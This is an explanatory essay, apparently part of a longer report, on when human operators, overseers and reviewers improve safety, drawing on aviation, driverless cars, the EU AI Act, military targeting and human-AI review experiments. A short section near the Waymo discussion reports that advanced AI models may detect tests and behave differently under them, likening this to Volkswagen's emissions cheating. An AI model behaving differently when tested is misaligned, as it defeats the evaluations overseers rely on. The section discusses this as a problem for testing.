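### Do pilots fly more safely because they could die too?

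A pilot on board has a stronger incentive to avoid a crash than any court could create, because a crash would probably kill the pilot along with the passengers. Many people find this reassuring, and some think it makes pilots fly more safely.

Accident figures give little support to the idea that pilots fly more safely because they share the danger. US private and recreational pilots have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, many times the airline rate. Both groups risk their own lives, so the difference must come from other things, such as training, equipment and having a second pilot. Sharing the danger may still have some effect, which this comparison can't rule out because both groups share it.

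Drone pilots are a better comparison because they stay on the ground. In its early years, the US Air Force's Predator drone crashed far more often than the Air Force's crewed fighters. But the Predator was also cheap and had little redundancy, and its accident rate later fell sharply even though its pilots were still on the ground.

Fear of death also influences only the choices that a pilot knows are dangerous. The pilots of Air France 447 had every reason to save their aircraft, but they didn't understand that it had stalled. The danger did not deter the Germanwings co-pilot, because he wanted to die.

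The claim is more plausible when people have time to think before deciding. A captain who suspects there is ice on the wings has a strong personal reason to refuse to take off, whereas a manager worried about delays will be safe either way. That is a reason to let the captain refuse, but it has little bearing on whether the captain or a computer should fly the aircraft once it is in the air.

### Learning from accidents

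Accident investigators need to know what happened, and people who fear punishment have a reason to hide it. International rules therefore separate air accident investigations from the search for someone to blame. Mixing the two can suppress criticism. The Voskhod 2 inquiry, for example, dropped its criticisms of both the crew and the designers in a bargain.

The UK will investigate automated vehicles in a similar way. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, government inspectors' job will be to find the causes of incidents, not to establish blame. Their reports may contain findings that let a reader infer who was at fault, but the inspectors can't give an opinion on fault. The Act leaves the government to decide whether courts can use these reports as evidence, and that decision could affect how freely witnesses talk.

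An operator can help investigators by explaining what the instruments showed and why a decision seemed sensible. US pilots have sent NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976, and the FAA ordinarily doesn't punish an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. A machine can't report a near miss that its designers didn't program it to record. But pilots may shade their accounts to protect their careers, and investigators can replay a machine's data without that worry. A repair can also reach every copy of the software, while retraining a pilot improves only that pilot.

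### Blaming the nearest person

Blame does have to fall on a person, or at least an organization. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

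One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the valve's position, and their instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management and design, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

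Elish describes similar coverage of Air France 447. French investigators listed several causes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Some mentioned only late in their stories that Airbus had known the speed sensors could ice up and was beginning to replace them.

Her best argument concerns how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over after a failure. If the pilot can't cope, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

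Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She is also writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, so the dispute is over how much of the blame they deserved.

She gives a counterexample herself. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s because of a software error. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Blame seems more likely to fall on the operator when the public hears about an accident before anyone has investigated it.

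The crash of an Uber test car in 2018 fits her argument better. The car's software failed to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, and Uber had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was looking away from the road and deserved some blame, but Uber had given one person the kind of long, uneventful monitoring job Bainbridge had warned about.

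Courts sometimes hold people responsible who were not at the controls. In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the Überlingen air collision killed the air traffic controller who had been on duty. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's company for their part in the collision.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, is about harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. With an ordinary machine, the user is responsible for harm caused by misuse, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine fails in normal use. But a machine that learns can change its behavior after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do in a particular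 situation. Matthias concluded that neither has enough control to deserve the blame, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

One reply is that a company can know how often its machine will fail without knowing when. If tests suggest one serious error in every 10,000 uses, a company that expects a million uses should expect about 100 serious errors. If it releases the machine anyway, it has chosen to accept those errors, even though it can't foresee any particular one. Similarly, the law often holds the owner of a dangerous animal liable for a bite without asking whether the owner could have predicted it.

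This is a good reason to make the company pay, but a less convincing reason to blame someone for each death. If the company tested its machine carefully, told regulators the truth and released something safer than the people it replaced, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the deaths it still causes. Societies already accept this for the rare serious side effects of vaccines, and several governments compensate the victims without looking for someone to blame.

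Many people would still want someone to punish, even when no one is to blame. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) and warned that it could lead people to find scapegoats. An operator would be the most convenient scapegoat. But by Matthias's reasoning, adding an operator who can't predict the machine either doesn't close the responsibility gap, because the operator has no more control than the manufacturer.

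### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats had been demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, which were meant to keep people responsible.

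The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. A weapon that keeps attacking after its target has surrendered fails this condition, even if an officer launched it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

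Neither condition requires a person in the loop. Auto GCAS seems to meet both. It responds to a pilot's reasons for flying low as well as to the danger of hitting the ground, and its designers understand what it does. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX failed the tracking condition because it pushed the nose down when the pilots had good reason to keep it up. It also did badly on tracing, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and it is hard to name anyone at the company who understood both how strong MCAS had become and how a false sensor reading would affect the crew.

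One difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons count. A commander, a soldier and a civilian living near the target may all have good reasons that conflict, and designers can't make a system respond fully to all of them. Tracing is hard to satisfy with today's AI, because even the developers of large models can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. If tracing requires that kind of understanding, nobody has meaningful control of these models, but if it only requires general knowledge of their abilities and error rates, a company could meet the condition by naming almost any well-informed employee. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whom Wilson and colleagues cite, sees problems with the popular notion of meaningful human control in three areas: compliance, dignity and responsibility.

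### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

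The article is closer to a safety rule than to a way of assigning blame. It requires the developer to make oversight possible, and a separate article requires organizations that use the system to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. But it is easier for a law to guarantee that an overseer has a stop button than that the overseer will know when to press it.

Companies don't have to comply yet. National Law Review reports that the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The business group FEDIL lists human oversight among the delayed duties.

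Other laws can reward a company for adding a person who does very little. The EU's data protection law gives people special rights over decisions "based solely on automated processing". Wilson and colleagues point out that a company may avoid the resulting obligations by involving a human. The EU's highest court narrowed that loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Wilson and colleagues also criticize a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, for excluding systems in which a human played a role. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

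### Who decided on the strikes in Iran?

The AI Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, where a wrong decision can be deadliest. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

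The cause of the Minab strike is still in dispute. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran the AI model Claude. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's maker, Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web (2026).

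These statements could all be true. An officer may have used software that worked as intended and approved the strike based on old information about the building. If we know only that a human made the final decision, we know who had the formal power to approve the strike, but not what that person knew or how long they had to check.

The number of targets also doesn't show whether human approval was a real check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so a single officer approving all of them could have done little more than glance at each, but 20 officers working continuously would have had almost half an hour per target. Investigators would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what they saw, how old the information was, and how often they said no.

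### When does naming a person improve safety?

Naming a responsible person improves safety if it leads that person to do something useful before an accident. The person needs to know about the danger and have the power and time to act on it. A captain who can refuse to take off meets these conditions. So does the person responsible for a company's safety information under the UK Act, whose best defence is to have checked it properly. A safety driver who has watched an uneventful road for hours may not meet them, and an officer with 86 seconds per target does not.

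If the person at the controls can't affect the outcome, naming them as responsible only settles who gets the blame. It may even make accidents more likely, because a company that can blame its operators has less reason to pay for a better design, and operators who expect to be blamed have less reason to report their mistakes.

Accountability would still matter if a machine's judgment matched a competent person's. Victims would need compensation, and somebody would have to decide whether to keep using the machine after a fatal error. But the company that built the machine, its managers and the organization that chose to use it can do most of this from outside the control loop. The need for accountability therefore gives little reason to put a person at the controls unless that person can also prevent accidents.

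## How could anyone show that a machine's judgment matches a human's?

A company that wants to remove the human operator because its machine's judgment is equally good has to support that claim with evidence. Matching human performance on a test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tester chooses the cases, and they may differ from those that arise in service.

Suppose a human gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, day or night, while a machine gets 1 percent wrong by day and 10 percent wrong at night. On a test with 5 percent night cases, the machine's error rate is 1.45 percent, lower than the human's. If 30 percent of the real work is at night, the machine's error rate on the job is 3.7 percent, almost twice the human's. A tester who knows the real mix can reweight the results, but only for conditions that someone recorded. Serious failures are also so rare that even a perfect test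 result proves little about them.

### 340,000 years without a failure

The 3/n rule, which earlier gave limits for Shuttle landings and automatic pull-ups, works for hours too. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour:

chance of no failure in n hours = e^(−λn)

With 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate λ that would give a clean record less than one time in 20. The chance of a clean record is e^(−λn), which equals 0.05 when λn is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/n.

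Aviation regulators want equipment failures that would destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run one system for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Running a thousand copies day and night would still take about 340 years, and a significant change to the software would restart the count.

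In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

Butler and Finelli also ruled out two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it is found, plot how quickly failures become rarer, and extend the line to predict future failure rates. They tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

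The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version is wrong with probability p, and the versions fail independently, then:

chance that at least two are wrong together = 3p² − 2p³

With p at one in a million, the result is about three in a trillion. That figure assumes the versions fail independently, but programmers tend to find the same things difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing directly for rare shared failures takes as long as testing the whole system.

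Matching a pilot is easier to prove than a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Suppose pilots' mistakes cause one fatal crash in every 10 million flight hours. To show that it matches them, a machine would need to fly 30 million hours without causing one, which 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would reach in ten years. That is feasible, but the machine would have to carry passengers for ten years before anyone had proof.

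### How aviation approves software

Regulators approve conventional software mainly by checking how engineers built it. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airliner software, developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, an autopilot might be required to disconnect if two altitude readings differ by more than 200 feet. An inspector can find the code for this requirement and see what it does at 199, 200 and 201 feet. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

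This process is good evidence that the engineers were careful, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

The process works poorly for systems that learn from data. A neural network that recognizes runways has no line of code describing a runway. Engineers show it labeled pictures, and training adjusts very many numerical settings until its answers match the labels. The code itself does much the same multiplication and addition for every picture, so a few pictures can exercise nearly all of it while testing almost none of what the network has learned.

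In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also says that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behavior fully through requirements, and can't separate that behavior from the training data. It therefore wants evidence about the data as well, including how developers selected and labeled it and whether it represents the conditions the system will meet. For the runway network, that would mean checking that the training pictures include fog, snow and worn markings.

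EASA's rules for such systems are still proposals. The agency sorts aviation AI into levels, from processing information in the background (level 0) to operating with little or no human intervention (level 3). Its November 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people (level 1) or works alongside them (level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It leaves out level 3, where a machine would replace a pilot, and postpones rules for generative AI. A second proposal, which would fit the framework into the rules for each part of aviation, was due in 2026, but EASA did not list one among its work in September.

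The FAA prefers to start from specific uses and build up, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. A policy statement from AIA, the US manufacturers' trade association, argues that the FAA should treat "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, differently from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. The distinction is useful because test results for a fixed network still apply the next day. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for systems that change during their operating life.

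The United States and Europe are waiting for a joint industry standard on machine learning in aircraft, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing. In August 2025, the two bodies expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on December 31.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since the 1980s, but on tracks closed to other traffic. On open roads, driverless cars are the largest case so far of removing the operator on board. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

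| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32 percent of them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

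The figures for serious crashes imply that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, even if the human figure is exactly right. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers the first 127 million miles and uses a benchmark that also allows for the time of day. It puts the reduction at 78 to 100 percent for serious crashes and 77 to 88 percent for all injury crashes.

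A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, is more independent. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, with confidence limits of 60 and 75 percent. Almost half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. That lowers the injury figures even if the driving is no better, but it can't explain why there were fewer crashes.

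These results apply only to Waymo on the streets where it drives, in cities that get little snow. Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, so no single version has a record this long. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. That method doesn't need mileage, but it can't show how often the cars crash.

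The benchmark is too low to establish parity, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. Even if they had half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would be about 90 percent lower than theirs.

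A low crash rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, either. A driverless car can avoid many ordinary crashes because it is never drunk or distracted by a phone, even if it handles unusual situations badly. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise. The car hit her and then dragged her along the road. A competent driver might well have hit her too, but would probably not have driven on with her underneath.

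### Deaths and remote staff

Fatal crashes matter most and are the hardest to compare. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash.

At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had been involved in only two, the difference could be due to chance. A single speeding driver who hit a stopped Waymo and died would noticeably change the comparison. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result on fatal crashes alone, so it combines deaths with serious injuries in its reports.

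When a Waymo car meets something unusual, it can still contact a remote worker for information that helps it interpret its surroundings. The crash figures therefore measure the cars and these workers together. They support removing the driver from the car, but they don't show how well the car would do without remote help. Federal crash data don't help much, because they don't distinguish remote workers who advise a car from those who steer it.

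### When a model suspects a test

All this arithmetic assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in service. Volkswagen broke that assumption by programming diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less until it was over. An advanced AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that an advanced model often considered that it might be in a test.

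A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. If it does, passing a million tests may show only how it behaves when those signs are present. Testers can disguise tests as ordinary work, but a model capable enough to do a skilled person's job may also be good at detecting the disguise. Records from real use are better evidence, provided the model can't tell which of its decisions someone will check.

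### Who has to prove it?

People disagree about how good a machine should have to be. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public has expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is better than nothing but not good enough.

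Human pilots never had to meet the standard for aircraft equipment. In the United States, a person usually needs 1,500 flight hours to qualify fully as an airline pilot. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 hours without a crash show only that the pilot's crash rate is probably below one in 500 hours. No regulator would accept that figure for an autopilot. A machine that takes over the pilot's job must meet the equipment standard, even if it does the job equally well.

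Regulators have good reasons to hold the machine to a higher standard. They can judge a new pilot partly by the long record of others with similar training, but a new kind of AI has no such record. Pilots also differ from one another, so one pilot's bad habit endangers only that pilot's flights, while a software fault is present in every aircraft that runs the software.

Waiting for proof also means more deaths if the machine really is better. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same 271 million miles would have had 55 more serious crashes. If regulators had insisted on statistical proof about deaths before allowing driverless cars, they would still be waiting, and nobody could have collected the evidence without those cars on the road.

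The company should still carry the burden of proof. It profits from the change, holds most of the data, and wants to alter a system that already works, as in the case of single-pilot airliners. But regulators can ask for more evidence as more people are exposed to the risk. Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, so even if its cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would probably not have had a serious crash that year. In 2024, it drove 20.9 million driverless miles there.

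Airlines can't start as safely, because one bad decision can kill hundreds of people and an airliner can't stop mid-flight. They could instead run the machine alongside two pilots for years, without connecting it to the controls, and record what it would have done. Investigators could compare its choices with the pilots' on millions of ordinary decisions. Few emergencies would occur, and for each one investigators would have to estimate how the flight would have ended if the machine had been flying.

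## Does human review still help once the machine judges as well?

Suppose a hospital has evidence that its machine decides as well as a competent doctor. Many people would still want a doctor to check every decision, which can do harm as well as good because reviewers sometimes overrule decisions that were right. At Überlingen, for example, the Tupolev's crew overruled a TCAS instruction that would have prevented the collision.

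### When does review remove more errors than it adds?

Three rates settle the question. Let e be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of the machine's right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors (c = 50 percent) and spoils one right decision in 200 (f = 0.5 percent). Over 100,000 decisions, the results depend heavily on how good the machine is:

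| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 450 | 5,450 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 495 | 995 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 500 | 550 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but the best machine leaves few errors to correct and many right decisions to spoil. Review corrects as many errors as it introduces when the machine's error rate, e, equals f ÷ (c + f), where c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right decisions the reviewer spoils. For this reviewer, that rate is about 1 percent.

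Holding c at 50 percent favors review, because people who rarely see an error watch less carefully and lose practice. If a reviewer approves everything, c and f are both zero, and the review adds cost without changing any decisions.

### Weighing errors by harm

Human review can save money even when it adds errors, because some errors matter far more than others. Suppose the best machine in the table makes a million decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. Each error costs $1,000, except for one catastrophe that costs $20 million. The reviewer has an even chance of catching the catastrophe, which saves $10 million on average, and saves another $500,000 by correcting half of the other errors. The reviewer also changes 4,995 right decisions to wrong ones, which costs about $5 million. Overall, review makes errors more than five times as common but saves about $5.5 million.

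That assumes the reviewer's own mistakes are all small. If one of the 4,995 spoiled decisions also costs $20 million, review loses about $14.5 million. As long as doing nothing is safe, a reviewer who can only stop an action, such as a payment, is less likely to cause a disaster than one who can order a different action.

Reviewers' time costs money too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes it. Review is worthwhile for a particular decision only if:

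chance the machine is wrong > chance of an error after review + (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $5 and leaves a 0.5 percent chance of error, a decision where a mistake would cost $1,000 is worth reviewing when the machine's chance of being wrong is above 1 percent. If a mistake would cost $100, the machine's chance of being wrong has to be above 5.5 percent. Using one confidence threshold for all decisions would therefore waste reviews on cheap mistakes or let expensive ones through.

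### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

We can't tell whether review helps just from knowing that the reviewer and the machine are equally accurate, because a reviewer's accuracy when working alone doesn't determine c and f. In the earlier example, a pilot and a machine each got 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Suppose every decision is a yes or a no. If they never get the same decision wrong, they disagree 20 times, and each is right in 10 of those cases.

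Someone then has to settle the disagreements. If the pilot always insists or always gives way, 10 errors remain, and tossing a coin would also leave 10 on average. But a pilot who can tell which answer is right 80 percent of the time leaves only 4 errors. This also depends on the pilot and the machine making different mistakes. If they share 8 of their 10 mistakes, they disagree only 4 times, and the same pilot leaves almost 9 errors.

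Human and AI mistakes seem to overlap more on some tasks than on others. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and models made systematically different errors that tended to cancel out.

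In forecasting, human and machine errors overlap more. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people and language models tended to be wrong in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

Byun and Wilder also showed mathematically why this matters to someone who isn't sure how good the AI is. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person can give the AI's answer a small weight and be certain of improving on average. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, this is guaranteed only when the AI is informative enough, or the person's own judgment is poor enough, to make up for the overlap.

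People can also fail to notice that they and the AI are relying on the same information. An analyst who has read a news report may treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even though the AI relied on the same report. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this double counting can lead a person to make worse decisions with an informative AI than without it.

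### What experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of the earlier research. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23.

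The average combines two opposite results. Combining a person with an AI did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better. Equal ability falls between these cases, so combining a person and an AI that are equally good may have little effect on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same method for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the pilot example, where the gain depended on picking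 the right answer in a disagreement.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

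Both analyses slightly underestimate the combination's relative performance, especially when the person and the AI are about equally capable. If they are equally capable, chance decides which scores higher in a given experiment, and the researchers then compare the combination with that higher score. This bias probably can't explain a loss as large as 0.54. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work instead of both making the whole decision, though the experiments differed in too many ways to show that the division was the cause.

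### Doctors with and without AI

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customized GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Graders scored the reasoning and conclusions without knowing who or what had produced them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each on skin disease. The doctors answered, saw an AI's answer with the texts it cited, and could then change their answers.

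| Experiment | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% or 90% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if second |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Everett and colleagues give both figures for AI alone, in different parts of their paper. They based the score on only 30 AI answers, and the AI's lead over the doctors who used AI could be due to chance.

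Chanda and colleagues published the counts needed to fill in the break-even condition. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, so e was 12.5 percent. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92 cases, so c was 34 percent. It was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases the AI had got right, so f was 10.4 percent. Overall, the doctors' involvement added 36 errors. With these values of c and f, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 24 percent of the time for the doctors' final say to reduce errors.

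Too little trust in the AI caused more of the added errors than too much. In 61 of the 67, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and didn't accept the AI's correct one. Too much trust showed up mainly when the AI was wrong and the doctor was right. In those cases, doctors gave up their correct answer 15 times out of 23 when they thought a cited text supported the AI, and 2 times out of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, but they suggest citations can make it harder to tell who is right.

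These doctors performed much worse than the AI, so the experiment can't show what doctors who matched it would achieve. The experiment also used a fairly weak model that a hospital could run on its own computers. With the same search system, GPT-5 answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly. A stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct, so doctors who behaved the same way would do more harm.

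### Forecasting near parity

People and AI systems are more evenly matched at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a more direct contest in early 2026. Ten professionals beat a team of the best bots by an average of 1.25 points over 99 questions, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the previous contest, in 2025.

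It is less clear whether combining human and machine judgments helps when the two are equally accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that language models improved forecasts from markets and crowds that were more accurate than the models. The benefit roughly halved if the model saw the market or crowd forecast before making its own, which is a good reason to collect the two separately.

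*ForecastGym* (2026) found no such gain. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model scored 21.7 and a prediction market scored 17.6. A blend with 80 percent of the weight on the market scored 17.9, slightly worse than the market alone.

How people use the AI may matter as much as how good it is. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had students and other adults in Berkeley, California, forecast real events. Lower scores are better: people without AI scored 14.7, and the AI models averaged 5.5. Nine people who used AI mainly to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered "50 percent" every time. Another nine scored 3.8 by going back and forth with the AI and questioning both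 its reasoning and their own. The result is only a hint, because the groups are tiny and Ming sorted people into them after watching how they worked. But checking a prior guess sounds much like what many organizations mean by human review.

### Reviewing code

Evidence from software is thinner, because the available studies describe how reviewers behave but don't count the faults that get through. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human and AI reviewers seemed to look for different things. More than 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked about testing, checked whether they understood the code and passed on knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5 percent of the changes suggested by people and 16.6 percent of those suggested by AI. Adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion was right, since developers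 may trust their colleagues more.

The amount of code is itself a problem for human reviewers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what AI agents write.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on real patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to one that used AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

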